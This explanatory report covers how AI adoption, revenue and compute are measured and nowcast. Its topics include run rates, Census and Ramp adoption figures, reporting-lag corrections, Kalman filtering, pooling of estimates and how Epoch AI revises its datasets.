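AI companies often quote run rates, such as one month's revenue multiplied by 12, because annual accounts are out of date by the time they appear. A run rate measures the current pace of sales, so for a growing company it is higher than the revenue for the year just ended.

Suppose a company's monthly revenue grows by the same percentage every month of the year and reaches $1 billion in December. Its run rate is then $12 billion. The table shows its actual revenue for the year at different growth rates.

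| Growth over the year | Revenue for the year | Run rate ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.0 billion | 1.0 |
| 3.4-fold | $7.3 billion | 1.6 |
| 7-fold | $5.7 billion | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | $5.2 billion | 2.3 |

In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's run rate had grown 3.4-fold a year since it passed $1 billion, while Anthropic's had grown 10-fold a year, slowing to 7-fold after July 2025. At these growth rates, a comparison of one company's run rate with another's annual revenue could be off by more than a factor of two.

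The run rate also depends on the period used to calculate it. The company that grew 7-fold has a run rate of $12 billion if it multiplies December's revenue by 12, but $10.3 billion if it multiplies the last quarter's by four. A company can quote whichever is higher, and press reports often don't specify which period it used. Some companies also count sales through cloud partners in full, while others count only their own share, and OpenAI and Anthropic differed on this in 2025.

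Multiplying by 12 assumes that customers will keep spending at the same rate, which was easier to defend when most of them paid fixed subscriptions. The Decoder reports that providers have been moving to usage-based pricing, including GitHub, which began the change for its Copilot coding assistant in June 2026. Customers can cut usage-based spending within days. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* found almost no growth in token spending in August and September 2026, after rapid growth earlier in the year.

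Run rates are still useful for following fast changes. Epoch AI extrapolated from them that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026, but warned that such rapid growth often slows. By late July, PYMNTS was reporting that Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI.

### The US Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official measure of AI use by American firms. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026), so each business receives the survey once every 12 weeks. The sample represents non-farm businesses with employees and receipts of at least $1,000 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026), so it leaves out self-employed people with no staff.

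In November 2025 the bureau broadened its question, and it has since asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of businesses were using AI in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% between 21 September and 4 October 2026.

Sampling error is a minor problem, but the low response rate is more serious. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the bureau received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. With an adoption rate of 18%, random sampling alone would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point. But only about 10% of businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026. If 18% of those used AI but only 12% of the others did, the true rate would be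 12.6%. The bureau can adjust for differences in size and industry, but it can't tell whether businesses that don't respond are also less likely to use AI.

Successive rounds also go to different businesses, so a small change between rounds may only reflect a difference between panels. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) therefore averages six rounds, which covers every panel once. The average for firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7% in October 2026. It includes readings up to ten weeks older than the latest, so it lags by about five weeks when adoption is rising steadily.

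The bureau's headline rate gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 300,000. This matters because firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workers, according to Allen's figures. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%.

Allen compares the bureau's 18% with a November 2025 survey of senior executives, in which firms using AI accounted for 78% of employment. He says much of the difference arises because the executives' survey included more large firms and weighted firms by employment. But the bureau's own employment-weighted rate for about the same period was 32%, so weighting seems to explain only about 14 of the 60 percentage points. Executives may also know about more of their firms' AI use, count smaller amounts of it or feel pressure to report it. In a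 third survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work.

Weighting can also affect the apparent trend. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the bureau's employment-weighted rate had recently fallen by a point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Allen finds that, on the same question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September. Both can be true, since use fell at the largest businesses and Mint described a shorter period.

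The bureau also asks whether businesses expect to use AI within six months, which gives forecasters an early signal. TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these expectations with later use. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The next forecast, based on responses from April 2026, was less accurate. It implied a rate of about 22% by autumn, but the actual rate was 24.6%.

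### Payment data

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see when its customers pay for AI. Its AI Index is the share of those customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. The index comes out monthly and covers more than 85,000 American businesses. It was 55.9% in September 2026 and 56.8% in October.

Payment records don't depend on what a respondent knows or remembers, but they miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. They also show only that a firm bought an AI product, not that anyone used it.

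The index's main weakness is that Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms. When introducing the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that businesses that choose its software may be more likely to adopt AI. SemiAnalysis describes the customers as far more interested in technology than typical firms. The sample has also grown from about 30,000 businesses, so a change in the index can partly reflect which businesses have joined.

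Other publishers sometimes drop this qualification. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, gave the September result as "more than half of all businesses". The figure appears to come from Ramp's data, and if so, the post should have said "Ramp's customers". The Census Bureau's figure for all businesses with employees was less than half as high.

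Ramp's token figures come from a smaller group, the customers that use its tool for managing token spending. Ramp says this group doesn't represent its customers' total AI spending, although the results point in a similar direction.

JPMorganChase tracks payments by small businesses, but counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. That rate can't fall while the group of firms stays the same, even if half the adopters cancel. It measures something different from Ramp's monthly rate, so comparing the two would make JPMorganChase's customers look more committed to AI than they are.

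Adoption rates of either kind are also poor measures of the amount of use. In October 2026, the median Ramp customer that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The index counts each firm once, regardless of how much it spends. Ramp's economist has questioned how useful the adoption rate still is now that more than half of Ramp's customers pay for AI.

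### Why the Census and Ramp figures differ

The two sources can be compared for the same months.

| Month | Ramp | Census Bureau | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 46.6% | About 18% | About 29 |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | 18.9% | 31.5 |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) attributed the undercount to the bureau's old question, which asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The new wording nearly doubled the official rate to 18%, so Ramp was right that the question had been too narrow. But a gap of about 29 points remained, so the wording explained only a small part of the difference.

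Respondents who didn't know whether their firm used AI can't account for all of the remaining gap between the official rate and Ramp's 46.6%. They made up 10 to 11% of respondents in late 2025, so even if all their firms used AI, the official rate would have been at most 29%.

Ramp would still report a much higher rate than the Census Bureau if its customers had the same mix of company sizes as the bureau's sample. In September 2026, half of Ramp's small businesses paid for AI, a higher share than the 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees in Willison's average of the Census data.

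The definitions differ in ways that partly offset each other. Ramp counts any payment during the month, even for a subscription that nobody opened, while the bureau asks about use in the previous two weeks. This raises Ramp's rate relative to the bureau's. But the bureau can also count firms that use only free tools, which has the opposite effect.

The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that Ramp's customers buy AI more readily than other firms of the same size. Respondents to the bureau's survey may also ignore minor uses. Separating these causes would require payment records and survey answers from the same firms.

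The two sources agree much more closely on the change in AI adoption than on its level. Between March and September 2026, Ramp's rate rose by 5.5 points and the bureau's by 5.7. Ramp revised its method during that period, so the match may be partly coincidence. The bureau's figure is the better measure of the share of American businesses that use AI, because its sample is designed to represent them. Ramp's data are more useful for spending and for AI companies' market shares, which the bureau doesn't measure.

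Surveys of large organisations give even higher rates. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that the survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

### Router traffic and usage logs

OpenRouter's data show in near real time which models developers choose. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a week through the service and people used 1.4 trillion. This is a large sample but a small part of the market. Together, the two figures equal about 3% of Google's weekly volume ten months earlier, which was about 300 trillion tokens based on the company's stated total for October 2025.

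OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who want to switch between models. Its data don't cover consumers who use ChatGPT's app or companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to the venture capital firm a16z, coding and creative uses account for the most tokens on OpenRouter. That isn't a reliable guide to AI use in general, since OpenRouter attracts programmers and an agent writing software uses far more tokens than someone asking for a recipe. If a large customer moved its traffic to a direct contract, the drop in tokens would also look like a fall in demand.

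Developers' usage logs show in more detail what people do with AI. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) used 15 million interactions, with identifying details removed, from the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and its service for developers. Anthropic's Economic Index reports have used about a million conversations with Claude at a time, and more recent editions have also used a similar number of requests from developers. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT sampled about 1.1 million consumer conversations and excluded business accounts, so it understates use at work. Microsoft uses data from its own products to estimate the share of each country's population that uses AI, then adjusts for people who use other companies' devices. Its estimates cover more people than a study of one chatbot, but they depend on that adjustment.

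Each company has data only on its own customers. Claude is popular with programmers, for example, so coding makes up a larger share of its logs than of AI use overall. The companies also choose what to publish and when, and outsiders can't check how they classified the conversations.

Usage reports mostly give shares rather than totals, which can hide growth. If coding falls from 40% of conversations to 36% in a year while the total number of conversations doubles, the number of coding conversations grows by 80%. Researchers need a separate count of total use to see this, and developers usually publish one voluntarily, if at all.

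### Why compute is a poor stand-in for deployment

These measures are partial, but compute spending is an imperfect substitute because it covers more than deployment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But Tom's Hardware reported from Anthropic's prospectus that most of the company's compute goes to research and development. Much of that spending pays for training and experiments, which can keep growing even if customers stop using the models.

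The share of compute that goes to research can also change. If a developer doubles its total compute, the compute that serves customers grows by only 20% if research rises from 50% to 70% of the total, but by a factor of 3.3 if research falls from 70% to 50%. Developers rarely publish this split, so growth in serving compute usually can't be inferred from growth in the total.

The amount of work that each unit of compute does for customers also changes, as Epoch AI's performance index showed for agents. Caching increases it further.

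The available measures of deployment have grown at very different rates from compute, and from each other.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity | One year, published in November 2026 | 2.6-fold |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | October 2025 to September–October 2026 | 1.5-fold |
| Share of US businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 1.4-fold |
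| Share of Ramp's customers paying for AI | September 2025 to September 2026 | 1.3-fold |
| People's tokens on OpenRouter | Six months to August 2026 | 2.8-fold |
| Agents' tokens on OpenRouter | Six months to August 2026 | 14-fold |

Growth in adoption shares has to slow as they approach 100%. Ramp's rate can't double from 55.9%, whereas token counts have no such limit. A forecaster who assumed that everything would grow in line with compute would have overestimated the growth in users and adopting firms and greatly underestimated the growth in agents' tokens. Compute is more useful for setting an upper limit on deployment. If a claimed monthly token count is well above what the chips available for customers can process, it is probably wrong or includes cached tokens.

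## Combining late and incomplete data into a current estimate

Figures on AI compute and deployment arrive on different dates and often cover different periods. To combine them into a current estimate, or nowcast, a researcher has to align the periods, allow for data that haven't arrived yet and decide how much weight to give each figure.

### When the figures for one quarter arrive

The table shows the main company accounts for July to September 2026, a quarter of 92 days. The dates for TSMC and the cloud companies are their usual ones.

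| Company | Period covered | Publication | Days of July–September covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 27 April to 26 July | Late August | 26 |
| Broadcom | 4 May to 2 August | Early September | 33 |
| TSMC | 1 July to 30 September | Mid-October | 92 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 1 July to 30 September | Around the end of October | 92 |
| Nvidia | 27 July to 25 October | 17 November | 66 |
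| Broadcom | 3 August to 1 November | Expected in mid-December | 59 |

TSMC publishes each month's total revenue around the tenth of the next month. This is the earliest regular figure, but it includes sales of chips for phones and ordinary computers. The cloud companies report capital spending, which also pays for land and buildings.

Nvidia's reporting delay hardly changes from year to year. It released its latest third-quarter results 23 days after the quarter ended (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026), compared with 24 days a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025). The July to September data are still incomplete in early December because of Broadcom.

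Epoch AI fits the sales in these accounts to calendar quarters by interpolation. The simplest version divides sales by the number of days. Nvidia's financial quarters normally have 91 days, so its sales for July to September are:

26/91 × sales in the earlier financial quarter + 66/91 × sales in the later one

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the later quarter, up 21% from about $89 billion. Interpolation puts July to September at $103.5 billion. Using the later quarter's figure unadjusted would make the estimate 4% too high.

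This calculation assumes that sales were level within each financial quarter. If they grew by a steady percentage each day instead, the total would be $103.1 billion, so the assumption makes little difference to total revenue. It matters more for a new chip platform such as Nvidia's Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Spreading that evenly over the quarter's days puts $14.5 billion in July to September. If Rubin sales instead rose in a straight line from zero, only about $10.5 billion belongs there, and the rest in October.

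Nvidia's published accounts cover only the first 25 days of October to December, so a nowcast has to rely on the company's forecast for the rest. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the quarter that ends in January, compared with $115.8 billion in the previous one. That is 12% more in total but only about 4% more per week, because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. There is an extra week because Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January, which falls on the 31st in 2027. Spreading the forecast over the correct 98 days gives total revenue of $120.7 billion for October to December, while spreading it over the usual 91 gives $127.5 billion.

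The July to September estimate for Broadcom also depends mostly on a forecast. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the three months to 2 August, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports a company forecast of $21.7 billion for the next three months. Interpolation gives about $20.1 billion for July to September, of which 70% comes from the forecast. If Broadcom beats its forecast by 10%, the July to September estimate will rise by 7%. The number of TPUs is harder to estimate than the revenue, because Broadcom planned to increase shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, and gave no quantities.

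Some disclosures give a count for a single day, and the company may not say which day. Amazon reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in its results for the last quarter of 2025, published on 5 February 2026. Epoch AI thinks the count was probably current in February, because Amazon printed it outside the quarterly financial section. If so, it includes about five weeks of deliveries from 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2s in the second half of 2025, and at that rate five weeks would add roughly 130,000 chips, or 9% of the total. But Amazon may have counted only chips that were already running, which would leave out recent deliveries. These possible errors go in opposite directions, so Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggested an error of around 10%.

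### Correcting for reporting delays

Company accounts arrive all at once, but lists of events such as model releases or data centre openings fill up gradually, so the count for the latest period is usually too low. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that customers haven't yet reported, and epidemiologists with infections that laboratories haven't yet confirmed. Both use a table that sorts events by when they happened and how long they took to appear in the data.

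The table below is an invented example of how counts of large AI models might look on 30 September 2026. Each number is a running total of the models in a database.

| Models released in | Listed by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| January–March 2026 | 4 | 7 | 9 | |
| April–June 2026 | 5 | 6 | | |
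| July–September 2026 | 6 | | | |

The blank cells are in the future. To fill them in, the researcher calculates how much the totals have grown between columns, using only the rows that have a number in both. Insurers call this the chain ladder method:

- Between the first and second columns, the totals grew from 14 to 21, or 1.5-fold.
- Between the second and third, they grew from 15 to 18, or 1.2-fold.
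- Between the third and fourth, they grew from 9 to 10, or 1.11-fold.

Multiplying these gives twofold growth from the first column to the last. The database therefore lists about half of its models by the end of the quarter they come out in, so the six models listed for July to September imply a final total of 12. The same method gives 10 for January to March and 8 for April to June. Someone who read only the latest number in each row would think releases had fallen from 10 to 6 in a year.

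The corrected figure is still very uncertain. If each model has the same independent probability p of being on the list already, the standard error of an estimated total N is:

√(N × (1 − p) ÷ p) = √(12 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5) = about 3.5

A 90% interval would run from roughly 6 to 18, and the total can't be below 6 because six models are already listed. The researcher also has to estimate p from past releases. If the 50% comes from only 20 earlier models, the standard error rises to about 4.4. After one more quarter, the database should list three-quarters of the models. With p at 0.75, the standard error for a total of 12 falls to 2.

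The method assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose developers start disclosing less about their models, so database staff take longer to establish which ones are large, and only a third of the large models are listed by the end of the quarter. Six listed models would then mean 18 releases, but the method would still give 12. It would show no growth or even a decline while releases were increasing. A researcher would first notice the problem a quarter later, when more late entries than usual appeared in the second column, and would need several quarters to be confident that it wasn't chance.

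The method estimates only how many models the database will eventually contain, so waiting can't fix the error caused by models that are never added. Epoch AI's compute values for 2023 covered 44 of 70 models. If the database covered the same share of actual models, a final count of 12 would correspond to about 19 actual models.

The standard error of 3.5 also assumes that models join the list one at a time, but staff may work through one developer's releases in a single week. Six entries added together in this way contain less information about the total than six added separately, so the true uncertainty is larger.

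Estimates of running chips need a similar correction for the time between sale and installation, and this delay has probably been changing. Nvidia said in November that cloud companies had brought its Rubin systems into production in about one month, twice as fast as the previous generation. The rough estimate for early December 2026 is about 39 million H100e running if installation took a quarter, and about 46 million if every chip took one month. One month is probably too short for the whole market, because the claim comes from the company selling the chips and is about its largest customers.

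Later sales can help check an assumed installation delay. Epoch AI argues that customers who can't install their chips will eventually buy fewer, so healthy sales growth is evidence that earlier chips didn't sit uninstalled for unusually long. This check only works in retrospect. To secure future supply, customers may also keep buying chips they can't yet use, at least for a while.

### Bridge equations and mixed-frequency regressions

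Delay tables use only the history of one list. Economists who nowcast gross domestic product (GDP) also use other data that are published sooner. The United States publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, but some monthly surveys come out before the month they cover is over. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) reviews the main methods.

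The simplest is a bridge equation, a regression of a quarterly figure on a faster indicator that the researcher has averaged or added up over the quarter:

y = α + βx + e

In a nowcast of Nvidia's compute sales, y could be their growth over the quarter and x the growth in TSMC's revenue. The researcher estimates α and β from past quarters, and e is the error. In early December, TSMC has published its revenue for October but not for November or December, so the researcher forecasts the missing months from the recent trend. Suppose α is 5%, β is 1.5 and TSMC's revenue appears to be growing 8%. The nowcast for growth in Nvidia's compute sales is then 5% + 1.5 × 8% = 17%. If TSMC's growth for the full quarter turns out to be 6%, the estimate falls to 14%.

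A bridge equation normally gives each month in the quarter equal weight. That may be wrong here, since TSMC makes a chip weeks or months before Nvidia sells it. A mixed-frequency regression, which economists call MIDAS (mixed data sampling), uses the monthly figures directly and estimates their weights:

y = α + β × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M) + e

Here x₁ is the latest month and x_M the earliest. Estimating every weight separately would need a lot of data, so a common version uses a formula with just two parameters:

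w_m = exp(θ₁m + θ₂m²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all M months

With three months, θ₁ = −0.5 and θ₂ = 0, the weights are about 51%, 31% and 19%, starting with the latest month. Other values of θ₁ and θ₂ can put most of the weight on earlier months. The researcher must re-estimate the equation whenever the gap between the latest data and the target quarter changes, so the October equation differs from the December one.

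Bańbura and colleagues call both methods "partial" because neither one models the indicators and the target together. When several figures arrive at once, the researcher can't tell from the model how much each one changed the nowcast.

### Factor models and the Kalman filter

A dynamic factor model treats many series as noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, such as the overall state of the economy. This lets it use far more series than an ordinary regression could. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, developed the approach for GDP, using about 200 monthly American series that came out in 35 releases a month. The data had a "jagged edge" because some series ended later than others.

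They first cut all the series off at the last month for which every one had data, and used this complete block to estimate how each series related to the common factors. They then went back to the full data, including the later months for which only some series had data, and used a Kalman smoother to estimate the factors up to the present. Finally, they regressed GDP on the factors to produce the nowcast.

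A small model of this kind for AI compute could have one hidden quantity, the logarithm of the compute that is running. Two state equations describe how it changes from one quarter to the next:

c_t = c_{t−1} + g_{t−1} + u_t

g_t = g_{t−1} + v_t

A measurement equation connects it to each published indicator:

y_{i,t} = a_i + b_i c_t + e_{i,t}

- c_t is the natural logarithm of compute at the end of quarter t.
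- g_t is its growth rate, which can drift over time.
- y_{i,t} is the logarithm of indicator i, such as the total capacity of the data centres that Epoch AI tracks.
- a_i and b_i describe how that indicator relates to total compute.
- u_t, v_t and e_{i,t} are random errors.

If the tracked data centres always held 46% of the world's compute, b would be 1 and a would be ln(0.46), or −0.78. Logarithms turn percentage growth into addition. A small error in a logarithm is about equal to the proportional error, so a log standard error of 0.10 means a standard error of about 10%.

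The Kalman filter alternates between predicting the next quarter and correcting the prediction with new data. Suppose last quarter's estimate was 40 million H100e with a log standard error of 0.10, expected growth is 28% a quarter, and the random error u_t has a standard deviation of 0.08. For brevity, the example ignores uncertainty about the growth rate.

1. The prediction is 40 × 1.28 = 51.2 million. Its variance is 0.10² + 0.08² = 0.0164, so its log standard error is 0.128.
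2. A new indicator then implies 46 million, with a log standard error of 0.20 and so a variance of 0.04.
3. The weight on the new indicator is 0.0164 ÷ (0.0164 + 0.04) = 29%.
4. Moving 29% of the way from the prediction to the indicator, in logarithms, gives 49.6 million. The log standard error falls to 0.108.

If the indicator doesn't arrive, the filter skips the correction. Giannone and colleagues do this by giving the missing observation infinite variance, which makes its weight zero. The nowcast stays at 51.2 million with a log standard error of 0.128. After four quarters without data, the standard error would be 0.19, almost twice the original. The filter can therefore combine annual and monthly indicators, and its interval widens when data are scarce.

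That treatment assumes the observation is missing for reasons unrelated to its value. If companies stop publishing a figure when growth is weak, the filter will fill the gap with a forecast based on earlier, stronger growth.

The filter also shows what moved a nowcast. A new release changes the estimate only if it differs from what the model predicted, a difference Bańbura and colleagues call the "news". If the model had predicted Nvidia's data center revenue to be $107.6 billion, the November release wouldn't have changed the estimate, even though revenue was up 21%. If it had predicted $100 billion, with a weight of 0.6 on Nvidia, the estimate would have risen by about 4.5%.

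### Whether AI series are long enough

GDP models learn their parameters from decades of data. Bańbura and colleagues used 24 series, most of them monthly, starting in 1983. They tested the model on data from 1995 onward, so it had 12 years of history before its first test nowcast.

AI series are much shorter. By the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI's chip sales data spanned 19 quarters for Nvidia, 15 for Google and 11 each for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. OpenAI's power series has three points. A one-factor model with five indicators would need 15 parameters for the indicators (an offset, a coefficient and an error variance for each), plus those in the state equations. Eleven quarters of five indicators provide only 55 observations.

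The early observations are also of limited use because growth in chip sales slowed sharply after 2023. Fitting a model to the whole period might make its intervals too wide, by treating the slowdown as ordinary noise, or its nowcasts too high, by assuming that growth will return to its old average.

Any two series that grow quickly will appear closely related. TSMC's revenue and OpenAI's power capacity have both risen since 2023, so a regression of one level on the other would fit well even if neither helped predict the other's next quarter. Using growth rates avoids much of this problem, but leaves even less variation for estimating the relationship.

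Adding more data series improves an estimate of AI compute less than it improves an estimate of GDP, because many AI series share a source. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue in its estimates of chip sales, chip ownership and the running compute of Google and Meta. A factor model that treated these as separate measurements would count Nvidia's revenue several times and give too narrow an interval.

A full factor model is therefore premature for AI compute, but the Kalman filter is still useful. It needs long series only if the researcher estimates its parameters from them. The researcher can instead set the error variances from published intervals and the growth rate from chip sales, then show how the nowcast changes under other reasonable choices. For a single well-measured relationship, a bridge equation in growth rates may be enough. Either method should be used only if it beats a projection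 of constant growth. In the GDP research that Bańbura and colleagues review, models and professional forecasters clearly beat that projection only at very short horizons, especially for the current quarter.

Bańbura and colleagues found that surveys improved nowcasts of GDP, especially early in the quarter before other data were available, but daily financial data, including share prices, did not. For AI, the closest equivalent to these surveys may be companies' sales forecasts, which come out months before the accounts for the same period.

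### Pooling estimates of the same quantity

When a researcher has two estimates of the same quantity for the same date, they can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. For example, Epoch AI has two estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, one based on power and the other on cloud spending.

This requires a standard error for each. A 90% interval for a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard errors, so on a logarithmic scale:

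log standard error = ln(upper bound ÷ lower bound) ÷ 3.29

The power estimate is 1.74 million H100e with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, which gives a log standard error of 0.17. The spending estimate is 1.64 million with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which gives 0.23. If their errors are independent, each estimate's weight is proportional to one divided by its squared standard error. The power estimate gets 65% of the weight, and the pooled estimate is 1.70 million. Its standard error is:

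1 ÷ √(1/0.17² + 1/0.23²) = 0.14

The pooled 90% interval runs from about 1.36 to 2.13 million, roughly 18% narrower than the power estimate's own interval.

The errors in the two estimates probably aren't fully independent. If OpenAI left the same data centres out of its power total and its cloud bill, both estimates would be too low. The benefit of pooling estimates falls quickly as their errors become more correlated.

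| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the power estimate | Pooled estimate (H100e) | Log standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1.70 million | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1.72 million | 0.16 |
| 0.74 | 100% | 1.74 million | 0.17 |

At a correlation of 0.5, pooling barely improves on the power estimate alone. At 0.74, which is 0.17 divided by 0.23, the spending estimate adds nothing. A researcher can't measure the correlation from a single pair of estimates and has to choose it by judging which inputs the models share. If the correlation is anywhere near 0.5, Epoch AI loses little precision by relying on the power model alone.

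Pooling matters more for the end of 2024, when the estimates were 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, with log standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.29. These estimates don't conflict, because the gap between them is less than one standard error of the difference, treating them as independent. Pooling them gives about 412,000. With pooling, OpenAI's compute grew 4.1-fold during 2025, compared with 4.5-fold under the power model and 3.2-fold under the spending model.

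A weighted average can be misleading when one of the estimates depends on which of two readings is correct. Epoch AI's power model gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts meant facility power, which would put its compute at perhaps 1.1 million H100e instead of about 1.8 million. The spending estimate of 1.64 million is much closer to 1.8 million than to 1.1 million. If it is independent evidence, the chance that OpenAI meant facility power falls from 10% to about 3% by Bayes' rule. Averaging the two medians instead lowers the estimate slightly, although the evidence against the facility-power reading should raise it slightly.

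When one source is much more precise than the other, pooling them gives almost the same result as using the more precise one alone. Epoch AI modeled Amazon's total Trainium2 stock from satellite images and guesses about Anthropic's share of the chips, and estimated 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If we pool this with Amazon's own figure and weight each by its precision, Amazon's figure gets 94% of the weight, and the pooled estimate is 1.43 million.

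## How estimates are revised

A nowcast made in December will change as late data arrive, but published estimates also change when researchers improve their methods, change what they count or find mistakes. Users need to know why an estimate changed, because a new method can alter every quarter in a dataset, whereas news about one building usually affects only the estimate for that building.

### Four causes of revision

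Epoch AI revised its timeline for Stargate Abilene in April 2026. It had estimated that four buildings were running by 1 April, with 600 MW of facility power. After Oracle's post of 22 April implied that only two were running, Epoch AI moved its estimated date for reaching 600 MW to late May. It also reviewed Buildings 7 and 8 and moved their estimated opening from July to November.

In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates for Google's TPUs by changing its method, though Google hadn't announced any new figures. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI assumed that Google had switched to each new TPU model faster than in its earlier estimates, with the TPUv6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025. It also lowered the top of its range for Broadcom's recent gross margin from 70% to 65%. These changes raised its estimates of total TPU spending by 2.7%, the number of chips by 5.3% and compute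 by 36%.

Most of the extra compute therefore came from the mix of models. The average TPU in the data became 29% more powerful (1.36 / 1.053). Lowering the midpoint of the margin range from 60% to 57.5% cuts the estimated price of a chip by about 6%, so the same money buys about 6% more chips. Someone who compared total TPU compute before and after the update could have reported 36% growth, although Google hadn't bought anything in between.

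A dataset can also change because its publisher redefines what it covers. On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added chips smuggled into mainland China to its ownership estimates. It estimates that the smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia had already sold these chips, so the change should mainly move compute from one owner to another, but China's totals published before and after the change aren't comparable.

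On 15 April, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in the same dataset. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it hadn't properly subtracted them when calculating the "Other" category, which is the total minus the named owners' chips. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, and made other companies' shares too low. For example, a company with 5 million H100e would have had 23.8% of 21 million instead of 25% of 20 million.

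The totals for chips sold and chips owned should agree, and after the correction they did. Comparing them is an easy way to find double counting. However, the ownership estimates start from the sales estimates, so an error that affects both datasets, such as the wrong Nvidia prices in Epoch AI's code, won't show up in the comparison.

Some revisions have more than one cause. On 10 April Epoch AI cut the planned compute of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e. An industry expert had told it that one building wasn't for AI and that five others weren't the ones holding 129,000 H100s. The revision therefore reflected new information and also corrected Epoch AI's misidentification of the buildings. The Trainium2 revision combined new information with a change of method, which Epoch AI made when Amazon disclosed a count.

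### Construction progress and revisions at one site

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* is a log that software generates from the dataset. It labels newly added sites, "Buildout progress" and "Revisions" separately. Huawei's Wuhu site in China shows why users need those labels.

| Date | Compute (H100e) | IT power | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 November 2026 | 76,000 | 157 MW | |
| 1 November | 97,000 | 199 MW | Buildout progress |
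| 6 November | 53,000 | 197 MW | Revision |

Epoch AI estimated that another 42 MW of capacity opened at the site on 1 November, and five days later it revised its estimate of which chips the site contained. Without the labels, someone who recorded the site's compute on 31 October and again on 7 November would think that Huawei had removed 30% of it in a week.

Power hardly changed because Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power first and then calculates compute from the chips it believes are there. The previous vintage listed 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new one lists 22,800 of those, along with 33,300 Ascend 910Bs, 33,100 Ascend 950PRs and 83,600 Nvidia H20s. An H20 provides about 0.15 H100e, so the H20s make up nearly half of the listed chips but less than a quarter of the compute. Compute per megawatt fell from about 490 to 270 H100e.

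The log doesn't include a reason for the new mix. Epoch AI also changed the chip mix for another Huawei site, Horinger, on the same day, so the two revisions may share a source. Estimates for several buildings can need revising together when they depend on the same assumption. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the chip capacity of the site's buildings by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. If the true figure were 60%, all of those estimates would be too high, and averaging over the buildings wouldn't reduce the error.

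A change between two headline figures is the sum of growth and revision:

- Growth is the new vintage's figure for today minus the new vintage's figure for the earlier date.
- Revision is the new vintage's figure for the earlier date minus the old vintage's figure for that same date.

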